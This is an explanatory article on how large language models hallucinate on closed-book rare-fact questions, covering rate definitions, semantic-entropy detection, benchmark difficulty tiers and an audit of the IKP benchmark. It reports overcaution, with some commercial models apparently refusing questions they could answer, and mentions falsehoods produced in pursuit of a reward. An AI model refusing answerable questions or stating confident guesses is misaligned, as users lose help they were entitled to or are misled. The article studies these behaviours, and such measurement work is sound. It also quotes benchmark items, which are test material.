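# Hallucinations on rare-fact questions: how errors rise with difficulty and why models repeat them

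## What counts as a hallucination on a rare-fact question

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, produces text by predicting one word or word fragment at a time. Some of the text is false but reads exactly like the rest. Researchers call this hallucination, and short questions about obscure facts show it most clearly. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026), a test of 1,400 factual questions, asked models for the research subfield of the computer scientist Zhongzhi Luan and for one paper, system, institution or co-author connected with Luan's work. It told them to say so if they did not know. Claude Opus 4.6 answered high-performance computing, which the grader accepted as a match for the reference answer, computer architecture. Llama-3.3 70B replied that it did not know. GPT-4o-mini replied that Luan works on artificial intelligence, in particular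 machine learning, data mining and complex networks, which is true of many computer scientists but not of Luan.

A response to a rare-fact question can be a correct answer, an abstention, or a hallucination, which is a wrong answer that the model presents as true.

The question is also closed-book, meaning the model has no search tool or documents to read and must answer from its weights (also called parameters), the billions or trillions of numbers that training adjusts. Training has two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from a very large corpus, and anything it retains about Luan comes mostly from this stage. Post-training then turns this "base" model into an assistant. It includes fine-tuning on example responses and reinforcement learning, which rewards some responses over others, and it strongly influences what the model does when it lacks the answer.

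A model can work out some answers but must have stored others. For example, the town of Eliot, Maine, dates from 1810, and nothing in its name or location implies that year. General knowledge narrows the possibilities a little. Li estimates that a plausible founding year lies within a span of about 500 years, so picking one takes about 9 bits of information (log₂ 500 ≈ 9). If the model's weights don't hold those 9 bits, the model is guessing. A rare fact is one that few documents in the training data state in a form the model can learn. A fact can be rare even if its subject is famous. For instance, few documents may give the opening year of a famous bridge.

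### Borderline cases

The word "hallucination" is also used more broadly than this, and its uses conflict. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) describes a hypothetical model that reads a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street. Asked where Holmes lives, the model replies that he is fictional and has no real address, which is true but unfaithful to the passage. Closed-book questions avoid this conflict because they don't come with a passage.

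A hallucination can be defined relative to the model's training data or to the facts. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) counts a claim as a hallucination if the training data do not support it. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) count plausible falsehoods, and observe that the difference vanishes if the training data contain no errors, because the data could not then support a false statement. Real training data do contain errors, so a model may faithfully repeat a wrong date from a local-history website, which is a hallucination only under the second definition. A lucky guess at a date the model never saw is a hallucination only under the first. Outsiders mostly have to use the second definition for commercial models, because they cannot inspect the training data but can check an answer against a reference.

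Hedged answers are harder to classify. Suppose a model replies "possibly machine learning, though I'm not certain", and machine learning is wrong. *HalluScore* (2026) counts a hedged wrong answer as an error but not a hallucination, because the model has not presented it as fact. Li's grading rules for questions about researchers count responses that express uncertainty as refusals. Both approaches seem broadly right, but they allow a change in tone alone to change how a response is classified.

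The reference answer may also be wrong or incomplete. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that an answer that doesn't match may be a valid one missing from the reference list. The problem is worse for obscure facts, because fewer people have checked them. Li took many reference answers from Wikidata, a free database of facts, and later found that it dated Makran Medical College to 2015, while Wikipedia has 2017. After Li corrected a handful of such entries, some models' answers that had been marked wrong turned out to be right. Ambiguous questions cause a similar problem. Li's test asks in what year the Ottomans besieged Vienna and were repelled, and the reference answer is 1683. DeepSeek-V3.2 answered 1529, when the Ottomans also besieged Vienna and failed. These mistakes do more harm when comparing several models' wrong answers than when scoring a single model,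 because models that all give the true answer to a question with a bad reference will appear to share a hallucination.

### Three rates and what connects them

Take two imaginary models and ask each of them the same 100 questions.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 50 | 20 |
| Wrong answers | 20 | 20 |
| Abstentions | 30 | 60 |
| Accuracy (correct ÷ all questions) | 50% | 20% |
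| Wrong-answer rate (wrong ÷ all questions) | 20% | 20% |
| Hallucination rate (wrong ÷ wrong plus abstentions) | 40% | 25% |
| Wrong ÷ all answers given | 29% | 50% |

Models A and B give the same number of wrong answers, so which one hallucinates more depends on the denominator. Of the questions a model failed to get right, the hallucination rate is the share it answered instead of refusing. Model A is worse by this measure, because it answered 20 of 50 such questions and Model B answered 20 of 80. But an answer from Model B deserves less trust, because half of the answers it gives are wrong. Published figures called "hallucination rate" do not all use the same denominator. Li divides wrong answers by wrong answers plus refusals, as in the table. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) does the same but adds partly correct answers to the denominator. In the theory of Kalai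 and colleagues, the error rate is the probability that a model's output contains an error. Its denominator includes every output, even "I don't know", so it is similar to the wrong-answer rate.

A simple identity links the first three rates in the table. Write c, w and a for the numbers of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and N for their total. The share of questions the model did not get right is 1 − c/N, which equals (w + a)/N. Multiply that by the hallucination rate, w/(w + a), and the term w + a cancels, leaving w/N. In words:

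**wrong-answer rate = (1 − accuracy) × hallucination rate**

For Model A this gives 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, and for Model B 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2. (If partly correct answers form a separate class and sit in the denominator, the identity still holds, since they also belong to the questions the model did not get fully right.)

The identity matters as soon as questions get harder. If a model has a hallucination rate of 50% on every kind of question, it gives wrong answers to 5% of questions where its accuracy is 90%, and to 45% where its accuracy is 10%. Its tendency to guess is the same in both cases, but on the harder questions it more often has to either guess or abstain. A rise in wrong answers on obscure facts therefore doesn't by itself show that models are more willing to guess there, so accuracy and hallucination rate need to be measured separately.

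They are not fully independent, however. Suppose post-training makes Model A too cautious, so that it declines 10 questions it used to answer correctly. It now has 40 correct answers, 20 wrong ones and 40 abstentions. Its hallucination rate has fallen from 40% to 33%, which looks like an improvement, but it gives the same wrong answers as before and is less useful. Li suspects that something similar happens in several commercial models, which may refuse questions they could have answered correctly. The hallucination rate is also unstable on easy questions. If a model fails on only 4 of 200 questions, each of those 4 shifts the rate by 25 percentage points.

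### Errors that vary and errors that repeat

We cannot tell from a count of wrong answers whether the model would repeat them. At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next fragment of text, and a setting called temperature controls how one is chosen. At temperature zero, the program always takes the most probable fragment. At higher temperatures, it picks at random in proportion to the adjusted probabilities, so the same question can get different answers.

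Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All three were wrong, since his birthday is in autumn. A popular misconception is a different kind of error, because a model may have read it thousands of times and may repeat it whenever the subject comes up. Models can state both kinds of error confidently, but a remedy for one may not work for the other.

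Later work on this distinction commonly cites *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024). The paper distinguishes arbitrary wrong answers, which can change with an irrelevant detail such as the random seed, from consistently wrong answers, which the model learned from erroneous data. It also sets apart systematic failures of reasoning and falsehoods a model produces in pursuit of a reward. In one of its examples, a model asked about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes gave the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the incorrect G12D.

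They detect arbitrary errors by asking the question ten times and grouping the answers by meaning. Two answers go into the same cluster if each entails the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one. The method then computes the entropy of the clusters, called semantic entropy, which measures how spread out the answers are. The simplest version is −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of answers in each cluster. Ten answers with one meaning give 0 bits, an even split between two meanings gives 1 bit, and ten different meanings give about 3.3 bits. The method works without a reference answer. Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy scored 0.79 at telling wrong answers from right ones, which means it ranked a wrong answer as more uncertain than a right one about 79% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Since the test included wrong answers of every type, and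 the method can detect only those that vary, Farquhar and colleagues concluded that arbitrary errors made up a large part of the total. Their models were mostly LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral, which are small and old by now.

As models grow, a larger share of their errors may be ones they repeat consistently. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) calls an error self-consistent if the model's answer at temperature zero is wrong and 15 further random samples all have the same meaning. In the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, larger models made far fewer errors that vary, while the number of self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly. For Llama 3.1 8B on a set of science questions, semantic entropy scored 0.88 on errors that vary but 0.46, slightly worse than chance, on self-consistent ones. An answer that never varies has close to zero entropy whether it is right or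 wrong, so semantic entropy can't separate the two. The definition is strict, though. It splits a continuum in two, so a model that gives the same wrong answer in 14 of 15 samples counts as inconsistent, as does one that gives 15 different answers.

Researchers use "confabulation" in conflicting ways. Farquhar and colleagues use it for arbitrary errors. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) uses it for an answer that stays wrong whatever one changes at the time of asking, and calls an error that comes and goes a "semantic illusion". The sotorasib answer, which was right on some tries and wrong on others, is therefore a confabulation in Farquhar's terms but a semantic illusion in the 2026 paper's. "Arbitrary" and "systematic" are less likely to cause confusion.

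A systematic error need not come from a false source. Li asked GPT-4o for the names of the challenges in a Chinese hacking contest, year by year, and it returned an identical list of invented titles ("Maze", "Calculator" and so on) for nine different years. It could have produced that list without having seen it in any document. At temperature zero, a model gives its most probable answer, so a guess can look the same as a firmly learned answer. Most tests cannot distinguish the two. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) notes that existing benchmarks do not measure consistency, and Li's scores come from one pass through the questions at temperature zero.

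Whether a different model would give the same wrong answer is a separate question from whether one model repeats it. If one model always gives someone's birthday as 4 March and another always gives 9 August, each is perfectly consistent but they never agree. Now suppose that both models vary their answers, but each says 1 January on 30% of tries. Repeated sampling would show that both models' answers are arbitrary, yet they would match on at least 9% of tries (0.3 × 0.3), compared with about 0.3% for two models that pick among all 365 days with equal probability.

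Tan and colleagues found that, of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, only 9.6% led Llama 3.1 70B to make the same error consistently. So an error can be very stable within one model and still be mostly peculiar to it. But the 9.6% is a share of all those questions, including ones the larger Llama model answered correctly. The shared-error rate, the usual measure for comparing models, excludes these and measures how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. It could be a good deal higher for this pair.

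## How questions are sorted into difficulty tiers

Studying how errors change with obscurity requires a way to rank facts by obscurity. Ideally, one would count the training documents that state each fact, but developers of commercial models keep their training data private, so test designers use substitutes. Some measure how popular the subject of the question is, and others pick questions that existing models get wrong. Li's Incompressible Knowledge Probes (IKP) assigns each question a tier based on the first model to answer it correctly in a series ordered from small to large.

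### Popularity of the subject

*When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) introduced PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions made from Wikidata facts. Each fact has a subject, a relationship and an object, and the paper turned these into questions using one template for each of 16 relationships, such as a film's director or a person's occupation. It graded each question by the monthly views of its subject's Wikipedia page instead of counting the subject's mentions in a training corpus. Counting mentions would have meant matching names to people and places across billions of words, which is laborious and error-prone. For GPT-3, one of the models tested, it was impossible because OpenAI had not released the corpus.

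In *Head-to-Tail*, Sun, Xu and colleagues (2023) divided subjects into three groups. For example, they ranked films by number of votes on IMDb. The top films that together received a third of all votes are the "head", the films with the next third are the "torso", and the rest are the "tail". The head contained 767 titles, the torso 4,113 and the tail more than 7.5 million. When they had no data on votes or views, they used the number of facts or works that a database lists for each subject. For DBpedia, a database extracted from Wikipedia, this put 83% of subjects in the tail, compared with 99.94% of IMDb titles. A "tail" question can therefore be about a fairly well-documented subject or an extremely obscure one, depending on the source.

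Page views track how familiar a name is to a model. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) compared page views with the probability that 22 models assign to the names of people, places and things. The rank correlation averaged 0.70 and ranged from 0.51 to 0.85 across models, where 1 would mean that the two orderings are identical.

But a model can know a name without knowing a particular fact about its bearer. In PopQA, the correlation between (log) page views and a correct answer was only about 0.4 for the strongest GPT-3 model and 0.1 for the smallest model tested. This is partly because models can guess some answers. The name of an obscure town often reveals its country, and a model asked for the colour of something can do quite well by answering "red". Also, some facts about popular subjects are rarely stated. Li found that for subjects with pages in at least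 16 language editions of Wikipedia, models were right 73% of the time when asked for a name and 47% of the time when asked for a year. For subjects with pages in at most five editions, the figures were 30% and 26%.

The choice of popularity measure may also matter. *Beyond Questions* (2026) graded subjects by the number of statements Wikidata holds about them and sampled 200 from each of three levels. DeepSeek V3.2's precision, the share of its output that is correct, rose with popularity from 0.37 to 0.48. GPT-5.4 recalled a larger share of the known facts about more popular subjects, but its precision fell from 0.69 to 0.62.

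### Questions that existing models get wrong

Another approach is to choose questions by whether models fail them, not by popularity. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024) describes OpenAI's SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short questions designed to be hard for the best models of the time. Older question sets had become too easy to tell such models apart. GPT-4o and Claude both scored below 50% on SimpleQA.

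*The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) builds its Parametric test from questions that many users want answered and whose answers appear in Wikipedia, keeping only those that were difficult for a group of open-source models. The resulting 2,104 questions are hard but not necessarily obscure. A question could be difficult for the models because few documents state the answer or because many state a wrong one.

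This kind of selection also raises the share of questions with a wrong reference answer. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 candidate questions have a wrong reference answer, and that a model knows 80% of the true answers. If the designer keeps only the questions the model fails, 196 of the 980 sound questions remain. All 20 faulty ones remain too, because the model is marked wrong on them even when it knows the true answer, assuming it never gives the faulty answer by chance. The faulty share rises from 2% to 9%. It rises further with a better model. If the model knows 95% of the true answers, only 49 sound questions remain, and the faulty ones make up 29% of the set.

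Designers therefore need to recheck questions after selecting them, as the FACTS team did with human reviewers. In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) later found wrong labels, near-duplicates and an uneven mix of topics in SimpleQA, and cut it to 1,000 questions after reconciling conflicting sources. The cleaned set was still hard. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest score at the time, 55.6 out of 100 on a measure that combines the share of all questions answered correctly with the share of attempted answers that are correct.

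### The IKP ladder

SimpleQA separates hard questions from easy ones but doesn't grade the hard ones further. IKP divides its 1,400 questions equally among seven tiers, from T1, the easiest, to T7.

Li first asked GPT-5 to write questions, and 401 of these made it into the test. About 82% of GPT-5's questions belonged in T1 or T2 no matter how difficult Li asked it to make them, which makes sense, because a model can't write a question with a correct answer if it doesn't know the answer. For harder questions, Li turned to databases. Wikidata supplied 557 questions about institutions, landmarks and places, sampled at different levels of Wikipedia page views. Another 345 are about computer scientists, sampled at different levels of citations. Li used page views and citations to find candidate questions, not to assign their tiers. The remaining 97 questions are mostly handwritten.

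Li removed candidate questions whose answers a model could derive by rule, such as by doing arithmetic on dates. Li also excluded researchers with certain kinds of common name, and researchers in machine learning, a field on which models seem unusually accurate. If a question could refer to more than one thing, Li added details, such as the state for the town of Putnam.

Six "landmark" models then attempted each question. The smallest, Qwen 2.5 0.5B, has half a billion parameters, and the largest open one, Kimi K2.5, has about a trillion. Google has not disclosed the size of the sixth landmark, Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each question goes in the tier of the first landmark that answers it correctly, and questions that all six fail go in T7. For example, Qwen 3 235B got the founding year of Eliot, Maine wrong and Kimi K2.5 got it right, so the question is in T5.

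| Tier | First landmark to answer correctly | Example question (reference answer) | Questions from GPT-5 / Wikidata / researcher records / other |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | Capital of Norway (Oslo) | 166 / 6 / 0 / 28 |
| T2 | Qwen 2.5 7B | Composer of the *Enigma Variations* (Edward Elgar) | 152 / 5 / 0 / 43 |
| T3 | Qwen 3 32B | Founding year of Hunan Normal University (1938) | 51 / 94 / 35 / 20 |
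| T4 | Qwen 3 235B | First year of the journal *Cancer* (1948) | 32 / 111 / 51 / 6 |
| T5 | Kimi K2.5 | Founding year of Eliot, Maine (1810) | 0 / 100 / 100 / 0 |
| T6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Research subfield of Jeffrey Helt (distributed systems) | 0 / 141 / 59 / 0 |
| T7 | None | Body of water that the Bolshaya Khopa in Russia flows into (the Soyana) | 0 / 100 / 100 / 0 |

The rule only works if each landmark model correctly answers every question that a smaller one does. With six models there are 64 possible patterns of right and wrong answers, and only seven satisfy this condition, one for each tier. Li dropped the questions that produced any other pattern, about 15% of the candidates.

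Another model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, grades the responses. For most questions it chooses between correct, wrong and refusal. Researcher questions need a finer scale because computer science has few subfields and a model can guess a popular one. Dan Schatzberg's reference subfield is computer architecture, which a model that had never encountered the name might well suggest. The request for a paper or other evidence guards against such guesses, and the grader has a list of acceptable items. It uses four grades:

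- **Strong correct:** the right subfield and at least one matching item, such as Schatzberg's system EbbRT. This earns one point.
- **Weak correct:** the right subfield without specific evidence. This earns half a point.
- **Refusal:** the model declines or expresses uncertainty.
- **Wrong:** the model names a subfield that is not on the list, or invents details.

Only the researcher questions include an invitation for the model to say it doesn't know. The others come with a general instruction to answer directly and concisely. Researcher questions make up half of T5 and T7, 30% of T6 and none of T1 or T2, so if models abstain more often in one tier than in another, the wording of the questions could be part of the reason.

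### What the ladder builds into the results

Accuracy falls across the tiers partly by definition. Kimi K2.5 had to score 100% on T5 and 0% on T6 when Li sorted the questions, because those results determined which questions went into each tier. Li acknowledges that this inflates landmark scores. It may also affect models related to a landmark, which are likely to have learned many of the same facts. Four of the six landmarks are Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba, so the boundaries between the lower tiers partly reflect what happened to be in Alibaba's training data.

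A fall in accuracy is more informative for models unrelated to the landmarks, because the sorting rule doesn't guarantee that a model from another company will do badly on the same questions. The tiers also loosely track citation counts, an outside measure of obscurity. The median researcher has 6,859 citations in T3 and 325 in T7, and the rank correlation between tier and citations is about −0.5. However, the size of the drop in accuracy from one tier to the next depends on which landmarks Li chose.

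Dropping the 15% of candidates with inconsistent patterns may have removed some questions about popular misconceptions. Li filtered them out on the grounds that when a small model succeeds and a larger one fails, the question is probably ambiguous or the grader has made a mistake. Luck could also produce this pattern, and so could a well-known legend that credits the wrong person with inventing a familiar device. Asked who invented it, a small model might name the real inventor from a loose association, while a larger one repeats the legend because it appeared often in the training data. The filter would drop this question even though it is clear and has a correct answer. It is hard to say how many of the dropped questions were like this.

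Some misconceptions would survive the filter, but only in certain tiers. If all six landmark models repeat the legend, the question goes into T7. It can't go into T5 or T6, because Gemini 3.1 Pro answered every question in those tiers correctly when Li sorted them. Li compares models' wrong answers only on those two tiers, so the comparison couldn't include an error that every leading model makes. It could still include an error that many models share but Gemini avoids.

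T7 also attracts questions with faulty answer keys, as happens when questions are selected because models fail them, since a landmark model's correct answer is marked wrong if the key is wrong. For example, Wikidata still placed the streaming company Roku in Los Gatos, though it moved to San Jose in 2019. Of the entries Li checked, only about a quarter of those for company headquarters were right, compared with about 95% of those for founding years and all of those for where rivers end.

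A wrong reference answer or vague wording can put a question in too hard a tier. When Li corrected the answers to five T7 questions and ran the landmarks again, all five moved down to T5. About 30% of T7 candidates also moved to T5 once Li added an identifying detail. Kimi K2.5 could answer these questions, which had seemed to be about extremely obscure facts.

### The audit and Li's revision

In *Sanity checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), Benjamin and Lawrence reran Li's analysis and audited the questions. They flagged 131 of the 1,400 questions (9.4%) as ambiguous or incorrect, including 86 researcher questions (25% of that group), 45 from Wikidata (8%) and two handwritten ones. They flagged none of GPT-5's questions, but checked those less thoroughly.

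One of their examples asks which country Cape Simpson is in. The reference answer is Greenland, but Alaska and Antarctica also have Cape Simpsons. Another asks for Dan Suciu's research subfield, and the reference answer is programming languages. Suciu's most cited and most recent work is on databases, so the grader would mark a model wrong for answering "databases", which is arguably the better answer. Li had listed Suciu as a highly cited researcher whom few models recognise (18%), and the reference answer may be part of the reason for that low rate.

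The count of 131 is rough. The auditors flagged a researcher if the database OpenAlex listed at least two computer scientists with that name who each had 50 or more citations. A model may still identify the intended person, especially if one of the researchers sharing the name is much better known. The auditors flagged a Wikidata question if at least three entries shared its subject's name. That test misses questions that are unclear for other reasons, such as one about a film with four screenwriters when the answer key lists only one, and the auditors did not have time to check every question by hand.

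Shared names are also a problem in every tier that has researcher questions. The auditors flagged 31% of these questions in T3, 22% in T4 and about 25% in each of T5, T6 and T7, so the flagged questions are not concentrated in the top tier. The evidence that faulty questions are concentrated in T7 comes from Li's repairs, which addressed wrong answers and missing details in Wikidata questions.

Li agreed in the comments on the audit that the criticisms of the code and data were fair. Li explained that an AI agent and Claude Code had produced the paper, code and questions in about four days, and that nobody had reviewed them before publication. Li also accepted that the test could not yet reliably estimate the size of closed models, which the paper had presented as the test's main use.

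The revised paper drops 89 questions with shared names or ambiguous labels and bases its results on the other 1,311. Li released the list of dropped questions and the cleaned set in the project's code repository, Pine AI's *Incompressible Knowledge Probes (IKP)* (2026). If the original 1,400 questions stayed the same, the cleaned set still contains at least 42 of the 131 that the auditors flagged. Some of these may be harmless, because the auditors' test for shared names was broad.

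Li also changed the scoring. The original version subtracted a point for each wrong answer, and the auditors found that the released scores replaced negative tier totals with zero, contrary to the paper's description. A model that answered a quarter of T7 correctly and guessed wrongly on the rest would have scored zero, so the first paper described T7 as a hard ceiling that almost no model could get past. The revised version counts only correct answers. The best models score 22–28% on T7 under this method, and Li now calls the earlier ceiling a scoring artifact.

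The revision left some questions in the wrong tier. At least a quarter of the 201 models correctly answer each of nine T7 questions, and 64% correctly answer the one about the researcher Ivan Beschastnikh. Li says these nine belong in T5 or T6.

### How a faulty key can look like a shared error

If a question's reference answer is wrong, two models that both give the true answer will appear to share a hallucination. A likely example is the question of when the nursing school at the University of Texas at Austin was founded. The reference answer is 1890, when the school opened in Galveston. The university first taught nursing in Austin in 1960, and the programme formally became part of it in 1976. Benjamin and Lawrence found that models often give one of the two later dates. Two models that both answer 1976 appear to have made the same error, but they may both have learned a true fact about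 the school and interpreted the question differently from Li.

A few questions with wrong keys can change the measured shared-error rate a lot, because there may be few questions that two good models both get wrong. Suppose two models both fail 20 questions with sound keys and never give the same wrong answer, so their true shared-error rate is zero. Now add two questions with wrong keys, where both models give the true answer. The measured rate becomes 2/22, or 9%. More generally, if two models are both wrong on *b* questions with sound keys and give the same wrong answer on *s* of them, adding *f* such faulty questions changes the rate from *s*/*b* to (*s* + *f*)/(*b* + *f*). These questions can raise the rate but never lower it, so they can't explain why a measured rate is close to zero.

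Ambiguous names can raise or lower the rate. If two models both place Cape Simpson in the United States, the shared answer adds a false match, which raises the rate. If one answers the United States and the other Antarctica, the question counts as one that both got wrong but not as a match, which lowers the rate.

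## How error rates change from common to obscure facts

Models of very different sizes score almost equally well on well-known facts. In T1, the easiest tier of IKP, Li measured 87% accuracy for Llama 3.2 1B, which has about a billion parameters, and 100% for GPT-5.5. In T5, they scored 0% and 95%. The table shows accuracy by tier for eight of the 201 models tested, with sizes where the developer has published them.

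| Model | Parameters | T1 | T2 | T3 | T4 | T5 | T6 | T7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1 billion | 87% | 60% | 13% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | 97% | 96% | 51% | 26% | 3% | 1% | 1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 27 billion | 98% | 98% | 64% | 36% | 15% | 6% | 8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 71 billion | 98% | 99% | 84% | 71% | 30% | 10% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 671 billion | 99% | 100% | 96% | 83% | 61% | 17% | 6% |
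| GPT-5.1 | not published | 99% | 98% | 97% | 86% | 66% | 27% | 8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | not published | 99% | 99% | 99% | 94% | 91% | 60% | 20% |
| GPT-5.5 | not published | 100% | 100% | 99% | 96% | 95% | 67% | 20% |

The stronger the model, the harder the tier at which its accuracy drops most. The largest drop between neighbouring tiers is from T2 to T3 for Llama 3.1 8B, T4 to T5 for Llama 3.3 70B, T5 to T6 for DeepSeek-V3.2, and T6 to T7 for GPT-5.5. None of these models is a landmark, so the sorting rule did not guarantee this pattern, although it did determine how much harder each tier is than the last.

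Low accuracy doesn't always mean that a model lacks the facts. DeepSeek V4 Pro can answer directly or write out some reasoning first, using the same weights. When answering T6 questions directly, it scored 16% and declined about 76% of them. When reasoning first, it scored 46% and declined 14%. Reasoning may help a model retrieve a fact but can't add one to the weights, so the model probably held many facts that it didn't state. This case is extreme, since Li found that reasoning raised overall accuracy by an average of 2.3 percentage points across 30 such comparisons. The benefit was largest in T3 and T4 and disappeared in T7.

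### Each tier as an S-shaped curve

Li describes accuracy in each tier as an S-shaped function of model size:

**Tᵢ(N) = Lᵢ / (1 + exp(−kᵢ(log N − mᵢ)))**

Here Tᵢ(N) is the accuracy in tier i of a model with N parameters. Lᵢ is the ceiling that accuracy approaches in very large models, and kᵢ sets how steeply the curve climbs. The midpoint, mᵢ, is the value of log N at which accuracy reaches half the ceiling. The slope is kᵢTᵢ(1 − Tᵢ/Lᵢ), which is greatest at the midpoint and close to zero at both ends.

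In a hypothetical tier with a ceiling of 100%, k = 2, and a midpoint at 10 billion parameters, using base-10 logarithms, accuracy would be 2% at 100 million parameters, 12% at 1 billion, 50% at 10 billion, 88% at 100 billion and 98% at 1 trillion. The tenfold increases just below and just above the midpoint each add 38 points, while the outer two each add 10.

The shape makes sense if each fact has a rough minimum model size needed to retain it, and the facts in a tier have similar minimums. A model much smaller than that retains almost none of them, and making it somewhat larger changes little. Near the midpoint, an increase in size adds many facts at once. Beyond that, few are left to add. In the T4 column of the table, accuracy rises by 21 points from Llama 3.2 1B to Llama 3.1 8B, by 45 from there to Llama 3.3 70B, and by 12 from there to DeepSeek-V3.2, with each model roughly eight to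 ten times as large as the one before.

To compare tiers, Li fitted a straight line to each one, using 93 open models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters:

| | T1 | T2 | T3 | T4 | T5 | T6 | T7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope per tenfold increase in parameters | 0.072 | 0.144 | 0.275 | 0.297 | 0.224 | 0.077 | 0.022 |

A slope of 0.297 means that accuracy in T4 rises by about 30 percentage points for each tenfold increase in size. The slopes are steepest in the middle tiers because their midpoints lie well inside the range of sizes tested. Most models are near the ceiling in T1, and nearly all are near the bottom in T7. The seven slopes average 0.159, which is also the slope for overall accuracy. Overall accuracy rises in nearly a straight line because one tier steepens as another levels off.

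T4 consists of questions that Qwen 3 32B got wrong and Qwen 3 235B got right, so a steep rise between those sizes is expected. The steepness is therefore not a fixed property of moderately obscure facts. In a sample of much larger models, T6 would probably be the steepest tier. OpenAI's models already differ widely on T6, with 27% for GPT-5.1, 44% for GPT-5 and 67% for GPT-5.5.

Scores in T7 are harder to interpret. The median is about 8% and the best models reach 22–28%, but Li attributes part of this to lucky or partly informed guesses and to the nine questions that belong in easier tiers. Two other results suggest considerable noise. SmolLM2-360M scored 18%, close to GPT-5.5's 20% and three times the score of Llama 3.3 70B, a model about 200 times its size. It can hardly know more obscure facts than Llama. It gave wrong answers to the other 82%, so it seems to have guessed at every question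 and earned credit for some of the guesses. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed every T7 question when the questions were sorted into tiers, but scored 11% in the full evaluation. Differences of ten points or so between models in T7 may therefore mean little, though GPT-5.5's fall from 67% in T6 to 20% in T7 is too large to be noise of this kind.

### Separating lost knowledge from guessing

The wrong-answer rate is the share of questions a model fails multiplied by its hallucination rate. Suppose two models each have an accuracy of 8%, so they fail 92% of questions. The one with a hallucination rate of 90% gives wrong answers to 83% of all questions (0.92 × 0.9), while the one with a hallucination rate of 10% gives wrong answers to 9%.

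Real models differ by nearly as much. Gemma 3 27B and GPT-5.1 both answered 8% of T7 questions correctly, but Gemma answered 91% incorrectly and GPT-5.1 answered 16% incorrectly. Their hallucination rates were about 99% and 17%. The two models would look equally bad on very obscure facts if compared only on accuracy.

The next table shows wrong-answer rates from T3 upwards, with hallucination rates in brackets. (Li's per-tier table labels the wrong-answer rate "hallucination rate".) The bracketed rates are approximate because the published figures are rounded and some researcher questions carry half marks. They are unreliable where a model failed fewer than 10% of questions, so the table omits them in those cases.

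| Model | T3 | T4 | T5 | T6 | T7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 36% (100%) | 64% (100%) | 85% (100%) | 93% (99%) | 91% (99%) |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 4% | 4% | 31% (94%) | 72% (90%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1% | 5% | 5% | 15% (38%) | 20% (25%) |
| GPT-5.1 | 2% | 8% (57%) | 4% (12%) | 14% (19%) | 16% (17%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12% (24%) | 12% (16%) | 3% (3%) | 2% (2%) | 6% (6%) |

In every tier, Gemma guesses almost every time it lacks an answer. Its wrong-answer rate rises from 36% to over 90% only because it lacks the answer to more questions. GPT-5.5 is similar in the top two tiers. When it lacked an answer, it guessed slightly less often in T7 than in T6, yet its wrong answers more than doubled because it failed 80% of the questions instead of 33%.

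Claude Fable 5 became more cautious, and its hallucination rate fell from 38% in T6 to 25% in T7. Its wrong-answer rate still rose from 15% to 20% because its failures doubled. Llama 3.1 8B became cautious so quickly that its wrong-answer rate fell from 12% in T4 to 2% in T6. Llama 3.2 1B's fell from 42% in T3 to 3% in T6. So only some models give more wrong answers as facts become more obscure. None of the five models in the table became clearly more inclined to guess.

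Part of the growing caution may come from the researcher questions, which invite the model to abstain and make up about a quarter of T4, half of T5, 30% of T6 and half of T7. This could explain why GPT-5.1's wrong-answer rate dips in T5. If all of its errors were on the other questions, its wrong-answer rate on those would rise steadily, from about 8% in T5 to 20% in T6 and 32% in T7. But the invitation can't fully explain Llama 3.1 8B's caution. About 70% of T6 questions don't include it, and a model that guessed at all of those could not have a wrong-answer rate as low as Llama's 2%.

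The kind of fact also changes from tier to tier. Li found that models gave wrong answers to 37–47% of questions about founding years but fewer than 1% of questions about capitals. Models can guess any plausible year, and most capitals are well known. A tier with many questions about years will therefore have more wrong answers than a tier of equally obscure questions about other kinds of fact.

### Asking about things that don't exist

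One way to measure guessing alone is to ask models about things they cannot know. In *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) created more than 60,000 terms and names by recombining parts of real ones, such as "entermolecule chemistry" and a conference called "Methods in Intelligent Human". They discarded any that appeared in Dolma, a text collection of more than 2.3 trillion tokens (words or word fragments). They then asked models what each one meant, when it originated, where it was, or whether it existed.

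Any response that doesn't abstain counts as a hallucination, and saying that the thing doesn't exist counts as abstaining. No substantive answer can be correct, so the model fails every question in the sense used above. The wrong-answer rate therefore equals the hallucination rate, and how much a model knows doesn't affect the comparison.

Jung and Gonen ran six fairly small open models on the full set. The hallucination rate was 16.2% when the question asked whether the thing existed and 33.4% when it asked what the thing meant. So a model can recognise that a term is unfamiliar and still define it when the question assumes the term is real. Nearly all of IKP's questions assume that their subjects exist, so different phrasing might lower its hallucination rates.

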